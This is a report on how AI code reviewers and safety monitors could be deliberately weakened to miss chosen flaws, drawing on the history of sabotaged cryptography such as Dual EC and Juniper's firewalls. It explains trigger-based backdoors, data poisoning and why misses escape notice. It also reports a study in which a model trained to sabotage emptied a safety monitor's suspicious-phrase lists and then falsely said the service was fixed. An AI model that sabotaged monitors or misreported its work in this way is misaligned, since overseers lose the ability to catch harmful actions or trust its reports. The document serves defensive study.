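# Detecting AI auditing tools deliberately weakened to miss certain flaws

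## What AI auditors do and how one could be weakened

An AI auditor is an AI system that examines code, or the behaviour of another AI system, and reports flaws. Software teams use auditors to look for security holes in programs before release. AI developers use them to watch agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. A weakened auditor is one that somebody has deliberately altered to miss certain flaws while otherwise working normally. Nobody has publicly proved that anyone has done this to an auditor in real use, but an attacker would have an incentive to try, because controlling what a popular auditor misses could get the same flaw past everybody who depends on it, rather than just past the reviewers at one bank.

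### Code reviewers and safety monitors

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program by opening a pull request, a page that shows the lines they want to add or remove so that colleagues can check them before merging. An AI code reviewer reads those lines, often with the rest of the program for context, and comments on them. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for one such product, describes a group of agents that look for problems including logic errors and security vulnerabilities, and attach each finding to the relevant line with a severity tag. The product neither approves nor blocks the change.

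Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes an ordinary case in which an engineer proposed a one-line change to a live service, the kind that normally gets a quick approval. The AI reviewer marked it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step that checks who a user is. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

A safety monitor reviews actions in a similar way. It reads a record of what an agent is doing and returns a verdict, typically to allow or block the next step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Before the agent runs a command that could do serious damage, a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, and decides whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary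 from this record because a persuasive excuse could sway the verdict. It lets file edits inside the project skip the monitor because people can review them later, and a code reviewer can check them at that stage.

One of the blocked actions the company later reported was mundane. An upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the monitor blocked the attempt.

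Both kinds of auditor are now routine. By March 2026 GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, said its AI reviewer did more than one in five of the code reviews on the site. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that more than 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. In August GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. Agents drafted over 40 per cent of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to company figures reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

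*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) summarises a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47 per cent of whom work at organisations where AI agents review the code those same agents wrote. A seller of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact share deserves some caution. 82 per cent said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, but 58 per cent said they grasp the intent of such code without following every detail.

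Monitors spread even faster, because the company that makes the agent can switch them on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most individual and team plans would run under the monitor. An October update extended the default to most of the company's Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a counterpart called Auto-review.

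The case for relying on these monitors is fairly strong. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the monitor stopped 89 per cent of them. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Still, results like these give people a sensible reason to stop checking for themselves, which makes a hidden weakness in the monitor more valuable to an attacker.

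### Errors, backdoors and access

An auditor can fail to report a real flaw, which is called a miss or false negative, or report a flaw in sound code or behaviour, which is called a false alarm or false positive. The detection rate is the share of real flaws that the auditor finds, so a detection rate of 98 per cent means a miss rate of 2 per cent.

Anthropic measured its monitor's false alarms and misses before the wide release. The false-alarm rate was 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and the miss rate was 17 per cent on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The two errors trade off against each other. The first stage, which is faster and flags actions more readily, missed only 6.6 per cent when used alone but raised false alarms on 8.5 per cent.

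Even the auditor's own makers know its false-alarm rate much better than its miss rate, because they can test it on far more harmless actions than dangerous ones. A dangerous action enters the sample only if an agent attempts it in a real session and somebody recognises it as dangerous. About nine misses in 52 dangerous actions are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

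A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone who knows a secret can activate and that others do not normally see. The trigger is the input feature that activates it.

An outsider's level of access determines what they can check. With black-box access, a person can send a model inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds. With white-box access, the person can also read the weights and the architecture, which is how the model's parts connect. Customers who rent an auditor over the internet normally have black-box access. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access, though its billions of unlabelled numbers are hard to interpret.

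### General and selective weakening

Making an auditor worse at everything would be the crudest sabotage, and it would serve an attacker badly. The decline would show up on any reasonable set of test cases, and customers would move to a better product.

A more careful saboteur would leave the auditor's general ability intact and make it miss only a chosen class of flaw. For example, the auditor might miss one type of mistake in password-checking code wherever it occurs. But a tester who happens to include that type of mistake will see the failure, and a rival attacker who discovers the gap can use it too.

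If the weakness depends on a trigger, the same auditor reports the password mistake in anyone's code unless the trigger is also present. A tester can then check for exactly the right flaw and still not detect the weakness, because the test must also contain the trigger, which only the saboteur knows.

A narrow change to a model can leave its general ability largely intact. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's internal work. The saboteurs did not differ significantly from honest versions on several standard tests of ability, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They also caused no more trouble than the honest versions on most tasks unrelated to Anthropic, although some sabotage spread to coding tasks that resembled the training material. These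 models were general assistants, not purpose-built auditors, but a buyer who compares auditors by their benchmark scores would have the same difficulty telling a weakened one from a sound one.

### Four points of entry

The designer has the most freedom to weaken an auditor, because whoever builds it decides what counts as a flaw, which examples to train on and which instructions to ship. For example, customers of Anthropic's monitor can adjust three slots in its instructions, but the company writes the rest. A dishonest designer, or a single insider with enough authority, could build in a weakness before any outsider sees the product. The best-known precedent is Dual EC, a cryptographic standard for generating random numbers that many cryptographers believe the US National Security Agency designed with a backdoor.

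A supplier of training data has less control over the auditor than its designer does, but also needs less access. Auditors learn what flaws look like from examples, and developers get many of those examples from public code or outside contractors. Tampering with the examples to plant a behaviour is called poisoning. An honest designer may then train the weakness into the auditor without knowing it.

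An intruder can also alter the finished release without touching the design or the data, so that users install something other than what the developer built. Intruders have done this to Trivy, a widely used security scanner, though Trivy is conventional software and not an AI auditor. People who download a release can compare their copy with the developer's, but customers who use an auditor over the internet cannot, because it runs on a server they can't inspect.

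The newest possibility is that another AI system weakens the auditor while helping to build or run it. Anthropic already uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other agents. In one test that Treutlein and colleagues ran, a simulated employee asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The model left the memory fault in place and rewrote the functions that supplied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases so that they returned empty lists. It then reported that the service was fixed. The monitor would have restarted but detected nothing. The researchers had trained this model to commit sabotage, so the test is not evidence that ordinary models behave this way. But the change was small, and a busy engineer could easily have accepted it as a repair.

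### Why users rarely notice

An auditor's misses are harder to notice than its false alarms. An engineer who checks a false alarm finds nothing wrong and dismisses it, but a missed flaw produces no report, just as clean code does. GitHub's AI reviewer posts no comments in 29 per cent of its reviews, and a reader can't tell from these reviews alone whether the change was sound or the reviewer missed a flaw.

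Most of the figures that companies collect in daily use also fail to measure missed flaws. GitHub tracks whether developers like a comment and whether they fix the issue before merging, but both measures cover only issues that the reviewer commented on. The company also tests its reviewer on known flaws, which can reveal misses, but only of the flaws it thought to include. Engineers at Anthropic mark fewer than 1 per cent of their code reviewer's findings as incorrect, which is a good result on false alarms but doesn't measure misses.

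Customers reason in a similar way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a team at the software company Gusto that found a blocked action in roughly 10 per cent of its sessions, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. It is evidence of that, but a monitor with one deliberate blind spot would block nearly as many actions and appear just as useful.

Users also check what an AI reviewer flags more often than they track what it misses. In the survey that Kerner summarises, 74 per cent of respondents said they always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, while only 22 per cent said their organisations track escaped defects, the flaws that reach the finished product. Misses would eventually appear in those records. Developers seem to know that they should verify what AI produces. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48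 per cent said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. A report that finds no flaws is especially hard to verify, because the only way to confirm it is to repeat the audit.

Suppose an auditor reviews 10,000 changes, of which 100 are flawed, and a saboteur wants it to miss just 2 of those 100. The weakened auditor reports the other 98 and passes those 2, so its measured detection rate is 98 per cent. If it raises no false alarms, it also gives the right verdict on 9,998 of the 10,000 changes.

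An honest auditor that misses 2 of the 100 flaws by chance has the same detection rate as the weakened one, because the rate does not record which flaws were missed. There are 4,950 ways to pick 2 flaws out of 100, so if every flaw is equally hard to find, the honest auditor has a 1 in 4,950 chance of missing exactly the pair the saboteur chose, which the weakened auditor misses every time.

Spot checks can easily miss rare flaws. If the company pays experts to re-examine a random 500 of the 10,000 changes, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the sample will contain neither of the two important flaws.

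The example also assumes a fairly good auditor. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests that human reviewers had already commented on. Shown only the changed lines, the models found between 15 and 31 per cent of the issues the reviewers had raised. Newer models may well do better, and not every issue a reviewer raises is a security flaw. But if an honest auditor finds 31 flaws in 100, a saboteur who makes it miss 2 of those lowers the rate only to 29 per cent and hides the 2 among 69 ordinary misses. Sabotage is therefore harder to notice in a mediocre auditor than in a good one. Even if someone later exploits one of the two flaws and an investigation follows, the miss will look like an ordinary mistake.

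### Two ideas from cryptography

Work on weakened auditors borrows two ideas from cryptography. One is the digital signature, a short piece of data that a person attaches to a file to prove where it came from. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that the file is the one the key's owner signed, but not that its contents are sound. A developer who unknowingly trained an auditor on poisoned data will sign the weakened auditor in good faith.

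The other idea is a problem that no efficient algorithm can solve. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. An efficient algorithm can multiply two large prime numbers, but there seems to be none that can recover the primes from their product. Trying every possible divisor of an *n*-digit number can take about 10^(*n*/2) attempts, so every two extra digits multiply the work by ten, and a 600-digit number could take 10^300 attempts. Better methods take far fewer steps, but on ordinary computers the running time of all known methods still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

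Nobody has proved that this problem, or any other that cryptographers rely on in this way, cannot be solved efficiently. Cryptographers assume it because long efforts to find an efficient method have failed, but the assumption can turn out to be wrong. A large quantum computer, for example, could find the primes efficiently. Theorists use such assumptions to establish limits on what testing can reveal, by showing that anyone who could efficiently tell a certain kind of weakened model from an honestly trained one could use the same method to solve the hard problem. If the problem is as hard as assumed, no efficient test for the weakness exists.

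## How sabotaged cryptographic standards worked and were exposed

Cryptography has the fullest public record of deliberate weakening, and most of that record concerns a random number generator called Dual EC. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that writes technical standards, approved it in 2006. Anyone who knew a certain secret number could predict what Dual EC would produce next, but it worked normally for everyone else.

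### Why predictable random numbers break encryption

Two computers need a key to exchange encrypted messages. They make this key, a number that nobody else can guess, from random numbers. They also send some random numbers, called nonces, unencrypted to mark each connection as new. Computers can collect only a small amount of real randomness from unpredictable physical events, so they use a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into as many numbers as they need.

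The generator keeps a secret number called its state. To produce a random number, it computes a new state from the old one, then computes an output from the new state. Both steps are fixed calculations, so anyone who learns one state can compute every later state and output.

A secure random number generator makes it infeasible to work out its internal state from its output. An attacker who can do so needs only one nonce, which anybody on the network can read, to predict the keys that the computer generates afterwards. The attacker can then read the messages even if the encryption method itself is flawless.

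### The hidden relation between P and Q

Dual EC calculates with points on an elliptic curve, which is the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) that satisfy a particular equation. A rule for adding points combines two of them to give a third, and multiplying a point *P* by a whole number *s* means adding *s* copies of *P* together. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* is enormous, but nobody knows an efficient way to find *s* from *P* and *sP* on an ordinary computer.

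*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the algorithm and its weakness. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. From the current state, *s*₁, the generator computes *s*₁*Q*, drops the first 16 bits of its *x*-coordinate, and outputs the remaining 30 bytes. It then computes *s*₁*P* and uses its *x*-coordinate as the next state, *s*₂.

Now suppose somebody knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*, and sees one full output. They can recover the next state in three steps:

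1. They try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. The curve equation turns the right one into the point *R* = *s*₁*Q*. (It leaves the sign of *y* open, but this makes no difference to the result.)
2. They multiply by the secret number: *dR* = *d*(*s*₁*Q*) = *s*₁(*dQ*) = *s*₁*P*.
3. They read off the *x*-coordinate of *s*₁*P*, which is *s*₂.

They check their guess against later output and can then run the generator forward themselves, without ever learning *s*₁. The second step is impossible without *d*, and finding *d* from *P* and *Q* means solving the hard problem.

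A suitable *d* exists for any two points on this curve, so the backdoor is always there, but only someone who knows *d* can use it. Whoever chose the points could easily have chosen them so as to know *d*. The published standard gave readers white-box access to the whole algorithm and both points. That was enough to find the backdoor, but even a reader who understood everything in the standard could not tell whether the designer knew *d*.

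### From proposal to standard

The NSA promoted Dual EC through several standards bodies at once. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the United States was the only country to object to the whole document, and it supplied a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC with the same *P* and *Q*. Two years later, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

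In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the American standard, asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, a colleague on the project from the security industry, replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who has that private key can use the backdoor. Johnson added that a neutral procedure could generate *Q* instead, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and forbidden him to discuss it in public. Kelsey said years later that he had missed the significance of this.

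Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the attack by January 2005, and they applied for patents on both using and preventing it. Their application, which clearly explained the backdoor, appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST issued its standard, but went generally unnoticed until December 2013. By Kelsey's account, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the attack to the American standards committee in 2005.

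The NSA replied to the committee that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted devices already using them to qualify for government approval. It said other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST added an appendix explaining how to do so, but advised against it.

In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that Dual EC's output was measurably biased, and two Dutch researchers improved on his result in May. The obvious fix, outputting far fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker would have had too many missing bits to guess. NIST published the standard that June without reducing the bias.

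In the original version of the standard, programs could mix fresh input into the state, which often stopped the attack. A revision in March 2007 added one more state update after each request, and this made the attack work again. The official purpose of the update was to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done that without helping an attacker.

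Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow gave the public warning in August 2007, in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They showed that whoever had generated *P* and *Q* could know a secret that would let them predict all later output, but did not claim that anyone knew it. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, brought the warning to a wider audience and advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. He was puzzled because the trap seemed too obvious and the generator too slow for anyone to choose it willingly. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

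### Approval, payment and exposure

Dozens of commercial software libraries contained Dual EC, as NIST's own list of validated products showed, even though most cryptographers assumed after 2007 that nobody would use it. Validation means that an accredited laboratory has checked a product against the government standard, and many federal buyers require it.

Laboratory tests could not detect the backdoor. A laboratory gives the generator fixed inputs and compares the outputs with a list of expected answers. A product with the backdoor passes because it correctly follows a standard that contains the backdoor. A product that used its own points would have been safer, but the rules did not allow it to be validated. Theorists who study subverted software usually compare a suspect program with a trusted reference version, which would also miss this backdoor because the weakness was in the reference.

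Validation did not even guarantee that the software ran. The validated version of OpenSSL, a widely used free library, failed its self-test whenever someone enabled Dual EC.

The most important user was RSA, a leading security company that sold a toolkit called BSAFE to other software makers. RSA made Dual EC the toolkit's default generator in 2004, before NIST had approved it. iTnews' *RSA paid $10m by NSA for encryption backdoor* reports that the NSA then cited the algorithm's early use inside the government to argue for NIST's approval.

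On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on an NSA programme to influence commercial encryption products, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *Times* said that agency memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007 in a 2006 standard. The *Times* did not name Dual EC, but no other standard fits the description.

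In December, Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. He cited two people familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Several current and former employees told him that government officials had misled the company by presenting the algorithm as an advance in security.

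*NSA Spying*, a post on Schneier's blog, reproduces RSA's denial. The company "categorically" denied having a secret contract to adopt a "known flawed" generator, and said that in 2004 the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. A company that took the money without knowing about the flaw could truthfully have issued the same denial, so it doesn't settle whether there was a payment.

NIST advised against using Dual EC as soon as the September reports appeared. In April 2014 it removed Dual EC from the draft of its revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and told buyers to ask vendors whether their products relied on it (NIST, 2014). NIST published the final version, without Dual EC, in 2015.

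### Testing the attack on real software

A backdoor that is possible in theory may not work in practice, because real programs may reveal too little output or add fresh randomness at a moment that disrupts the attack. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014), Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack on software that protects web traffic. They did not know the *d* behind the official points, so they substituted a pair of points whose *d* they knew.

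The attack worked in every case the researchers studied, but the time it took varied widely. On a cluster of 16 processors, decrypting a connection took a few seconds with the C version of BSAFE, up to about an hour with the Java version, and between one and three hours with Microsoft's library. With OpenSSL, once they had repaired its bug, it took from about a second to more than an hour, depending on what the attacker already knew about the server, and longer if the attacker knew very little.

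One reason for the difference is that many programs expose only 28 consecutive bytes of output in a connection, while the attack works best with at least 30. Guessing the two missing bytes multiplies the work by 65,536. While studying BSAFE, the researchers found code for an unusual feature called Extended Random, which removes the need to guess by making each side send a longer nonce.

An NSA employee and an outside contractor proposed Extended Random as an internet standard in 2008, but the internet standards body never adopted it. The only reason they gave was that the Defense Department wanted longer nonces for "cryptographic parity", which the proposal did not define. Bernstein and colleagues could find no attack that longer nonces would prevent, though the feature does no harm on its own.

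The Extended Random code was switched off in the copy of BSAFE that the researchers examined, so it was possible that only special government versions had used it. Three years later, an engineer investigating faulty Canon printers found that they had it switched on. Matthew Green explains in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* (2017) that the printers were ordinary commercial models and had failed because the feature clashed with a new version of the web's encryption protocol. That RSA's customers shipped the feature in ordinary products makes an innocent explanation less likely but doesn't prove intent, and Green warns that with backdoors "you never really get absolute proof".

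### What the NSA said

The NSA declined to comment on Menn's report about the payment. Two of its senior officials gave the fullest defences, and at least one of them had already left the agency.

Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, said in May 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use. He had assumed that nobody else would adopt something so slow and ugly. He also challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, and said that nobody had done it, although Checkoway and colleagues had posted a paper in April that did.

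Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former director of research, called it "regrettable" that the agency had kept supporting Dual EC after researchers discovered that it could contain a trapdoor. He also argued that Dual EC was only one of four generators in the standard, that its use was optional, and that researchers had studied the concerns openly in 2007. Green replied that members of the standards committee had known about the problem two or three years earlier, while RSA was already shipping Dual EC as a default, and that nobody had told the public.

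In June 2015, the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* published part of a letter from a group of mathematicians and cryptographers responding to Wertheimer's article in the same journal. The letter (Notices of the AMS, 2015) observes that he "never issues a direct denial" of the backdoor and that he left out the reported payment and the NSA's suppression of discussion about how to choose the points. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* notes that an NSA spokesperson said Wertheimer had retired before he submitted the article, so it may not count as an official reply.

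The NSA very likely built the backdoor deliberately, although nobody has published *d* and the only direct evidence of the agency's intent is the leaked memos that reporters described. Anyone arguing for an innocent explanation would have to say why the agency blocked a neutral way of choosing *Q*, why it apparently paid for the slowest generator to become a default, and why its employees or close contractors made four separate proposals to expose more random output on the internet.

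### The replaced constant in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks sells equipment that companies and governments use to guard their networks. In December 2015 it announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The code let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt VPN connections, the private links that connect offices and remote staff. Juniper released corrected versions but would not explain what had happened.

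Outside researchers worked it out from the firmware, the software that runs on the device. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues collected dozens of versions that Juniper had published over nearly a decade and translated the machine code into readable form. When researchers compared a corrected version with a compromised one, they found that Juniper had repaired the VPN flaw by changing only a few constants, including the *x*-coordinate of *Q*.

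ScreenOS had used Dual EC since October 2008, with Juniper's own *Q* instead of the NSA's. Some time before the releases of August and September 2012, an intruder replaced that *Q* in Juniper's source code with another, presumably one whose secret they knew. They also changed the expected answer in the built-in self-test, so the altered generator still passed. An AI auditor shipped with its own test set would have the same problem, because someone who could alter the auditor could probably alter the test set too.

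In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS was protected against Dual EC because it used self-generated points and passed the output through a second, unrelated generator before releasing it. In fact, the version Juniper was then shipping used the intruder's points, and a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. The government-accredited laboratory that certified ScreenOS had also missed the error.

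Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in that routine had also missed it. The main loop looked normal when they read it by itself, but another part of the program changed its counter so that the loop never ran. Willem Pinckaers, a member of the effort, eventually spotted this.

The researchers also bought one of the firewalls and installed their own *Q* in its firmware. They set up three VPN connections and decrypted each from its own recorded traffic. They could not determine who made the 2012 change or why Juniper's 2008 release introduced Dual EC, disabled the protection and lengthened the nonces from 20 to 32 bytes all at once. As far as they know, Juniper's engineers made the 2008 changes, and the company has refused to say more.

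Testing a firewall from outside could not have revealed the substitution, because the output with the intruder's *Q* looked just as random as before. Anyone with the code for both versions could have found it easily, and Juniper had a record of the intended *Q*, yet it sold the altered product for more than three years. Juniper first responded by restoring its original *Q*, although it has never shown how it generated that point. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

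### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970, as journalists revealed in 2020. The company was already cooperating with American intelligence before then. Crypto Museum's *Exploitable weaknesses in a cipher system* describes how Peter Jenks of the NSA modified one of its mechanical machines, the CX-52, in the early 1960s. The original was strong if the operator set it up properly, but a bad setting produced a short repeating pattern that was easy to break. Jenks's version always produced a long pattern, but he could predict it. The company marketed this version as more secure, and customers ordered many of them.

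Crypto AG later weakened its electronic machines too, but this was hard to keep secret. During the 1970s, several employees who knew nothing of the arrangement found the flaws, and so did some customers. The company usually told them that the design was old and that a better one was coming.

One voice encryptor hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission. The chief developer, Peter Frutiger, realised this a few years after the product appeared, and Syria noticed it in 1976. Frutiger gave the Syrians a fix that made the device unbreakable. This infuriated the NSA, and he lost his job.

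A supplier that controls the whole product can weaken it without corrupting a standard or breaking into anyone's source code. But it needs its own engineers to miss the weakness or not care about it, and Crypto AG employed people who were good at spotting weaknesses.

### Comparing acts of sabotage

*Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson et al., 2015) proposes ten properties for comparing deliberate cryptographic weaknesses. It scores each property from the saboteur's point of view, so higher scores favor the saboteur.

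| Property | What it measures | Dual EC |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectability | How hard the weakness is to discover | Moderate |
| Lack of conspiracy | How few people have to know or cooperate | Low |
| Plausible deniability | How easily it passes for an honest mistake | Low |
| Ease of use | How little effort an attack takes | Moderate |
| Severity | How directly it gives attackers what they want | Moderate |
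| Durability | How hard it is to remove after discovery | Moderate to high |
| Monitorability | Whether the saboteur can see others exploiting it | Low |
| Scale | How many people it could affect | Low |
| Precision | How narrowly the saboteur can choose victims | Low |
| Control | How well the saboteur can keep others from using it | High |

The scores are rough judgements, and the paper rates Dual EC's durability as moderate in its text but high in its summary chart. The low score for scale, which seems surprising for an international standard, presumably reflects how few products used Dual EC by default.

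Schneier and colleagues wrote before Juniper's announcement and did not score Crypto AG, but the properties they describe fit both cases well. The Juniper intruder needed far less conspiracy than the NSA did. Getting Dual EC adopted took years of work in at least three standards bodies, whereas one person with access to Juniper's source code could have replaced *Q*. The substitution was also more precise because it affected only the customers of one product line. It was hardly deniable, because nobody changes a constant and its matching test answer by accident, but deniability matters little to an intruder who stays anonymous.

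Crypto AG did worst on control, meaning control over who could exploit the flaws. Dual EC scores high because its weakness depends on a secret number, and others can't exploit it without that number even if they know how it works. The flaws in Crypto AG's cipher machines lacked this protection, and anyone who found the hidden key in the voice encryptor could read the traffic. The saboteurs could rely only on secrecy, so they had to keep fending off customers and staff for decades.

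Juniper's case also suggests that Dual EC's score for control was too high, because the score assumes that nobody can change the constants. Juniper had built a generator with a possible backdoor into its product, which made it easy for an intruder to gain access by changing the constants. Anyone who held the original secret would then have lost access.

In their historical examples, Schneier and colleagues found that a saboteur who wanted control or precision usually had to involve more people and leave a design that was harder to explain innocently. A bug that looks accidental is easy to deny, but anyone who discovers it can use it.

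### What exposed each case, and how long it took

| Case | Weakness introduced | What exposed it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC: possible backdoor | 2006 | Mathematical analysis, 2007 | 1 |
| Dual EC: evidence of intent | 2006 | Leaked NSA documents, 2013 | 7 |
| Extended Random in BSAFE | Proposed 2008 | Reverse engineering, 2014; faulty printers, 2017 | 6 to 9 |
| Juniper: exploitable design (intent unknown) | 2008 | Reverse engineering, from 2015 | 7 |
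| Juniper: replaced *Q* | 2012 | Internal code review, then reverse engineering, 2015 | 3 |
| Crypto AG: weakened machines | Early 1960s | Suspicious staff and customers, 1970s | About 10 |
| Crypto AG: secret ownership | 1970 | Leaked agency histories, 2020 | 50 |

The dates for Dual EC start from NIST's standard. Counting from RSA's decision in 2004 would add two years.

Mathematicians quickly found the possible backdoor in Dual EC, and they have exposed other weakened designs, including the GEA-1 cipher for early mobile internet connections. But their analysis of Dual EC showed only that somebody could hold the secret needed to use the backdoor. Most people weren't persuaded that anyone held it until a leak six years later, and companies kept shipping the generator in the meantime. A strict rule would have been to reject any standard with an unexplained constant of this kind, without waiting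 for proof of intent. Instead, NIST kept Dual EC in 2007 because it had no evidence of misuse.

Nobody found any of these weaknesses by running the product and checking whether it worked. Ordinary statistical analysis did find a bias in Dual EC's output, which was a clue, but the bias was a separate defect and did not reveal the backdoor.

### Constants that anyone can regenerate

A designer can easily choose *Q* so that nobody knows *d*. The designer picks an arbitrary text, called a seed, and feeds it into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. That number becomes the *x*-coordinate of *Q*. The designer then publishes the seed so that anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same point.

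Because the hash function determines *Q*, the designer cannot choose *d* first and derive *Q* from it. They would have to find *d* from the finished points, which means solving the hard problem as anyone else would. *P* must be generated the same way or fixed in advance, since a designer who could choose *P* after *Q* could pick *d* and compute *P* from it. Cryptographers call constants with such public origins "nothing up my sleeve" numbers. Digits of π are a common choice.

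The NSA told Johnson not to discuss this idea, and Certicom's patent filing described it in January 2005. The finished standard included a version of it as an option. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, says that the option "seems never to have been used", probably because NIST advised against new points and would not validate products that used them. Juniper did generate its own *Q*, but it published no seed, so customers had to trust its word that nobody knew the secret.

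Even a published seed helps only if somebody checks it against the product. If Juniper had published one in 2008, any customer who extracted *Q* from the 2012 firmware could have seen that it no longer matched. The check would not have revealed the programming error that disabled the second generator, because that error was in the code rather than in a constant.

The designer also still chooses the seed. Suppose they know of another weakness, unrelated to *d*, that affects one constant in a million. They could privately try a few million seeds and publish one that gives a weak constant, and everyone who repeated the calculation would find it correct. Using π or another famous number leaves less room for this, although the designer can still choose which digits to take and how to process them.

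Other widely used NIST standards still rely on older elliptic curves that the NSA chose without explaining how. According to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, recommended changing the digital signature standard for this reason. Kelsey responded to such worries in his talk by saying that nobody knew of a serious attack on those curves. Rivest and Kelsey can both be right, since curves chosen without explanation may still be sound.

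The remedy is hard to apply to AI auditors. Dual EC had two suspicious constants, and a short formula could have generated replacements. A model has billions of weights, produced by a long training process that outsiders can seldom repeat.

### What NIST changed afterwards

Kelsey has been frank about NIST's mistakes. The agency lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. In an internal draft about Dual EC's security, Kelsey noted that he was "really blowing smoke" and asked for someone who understood the subject to step in. The drafting committee also played down outside criticism, and one member who championed Dual EC wanted existing products to comply. NIST kept such poor records that it later had trouble reconstructing its own decisions.

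An outside panel of experts reviewed the affair in 2014. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology drew on the experts' reports in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which recommended that NIST develop standards openly, use public competitions where appropriate and hire more cryptographers. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to judge and reject it.

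NIST finalised new procedures in March 2016. Kelsey had described the main changes the year before. NIST would list every co-author of a standard, whereas the original document had mentioned NSA contributors only in the acknowledgements. It would identify anything the NSA contributed, and would consider NSA algorithms only after public analysis. It would also publish the comments it received, answer each one in public and keep proper records of drafts and internal analyses.

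With these rules in place, Gjøsteen's paper on bias would have been harder to ignore, and readers would have known whose elliptic curve points they were using. But Kelsey thought the changes were mostly not enough to stop another Dual EC. Requiring an answer to every comment doesn't ensure that the person answering understands the mathematics. Kelsey put more hope in independent expertise, a different relationship with the NSA, and recognizing that well-funded attackers target standards bodies from inside.

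Outsiders have become more suspicious. In 2017 the NSA wanted two of its encryption techniques to become global standards, but experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted because they feared the agency knew how to break them. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reported that the NSA agreed to drop all but the most powerful versions. The experts did not have to prove that a backdoor existed, so the NSA faced a much stricter test than the one NIST applied to Dual EC in 2007.

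NIST said it would review its new procedures every five years. In August 2025 its website still listed only the 2016 edition, so any review had not produced a new one. The following month, NIST (2025) invited public comments on a second revision of the standard that had once contained Dual EC.

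## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors in AI models

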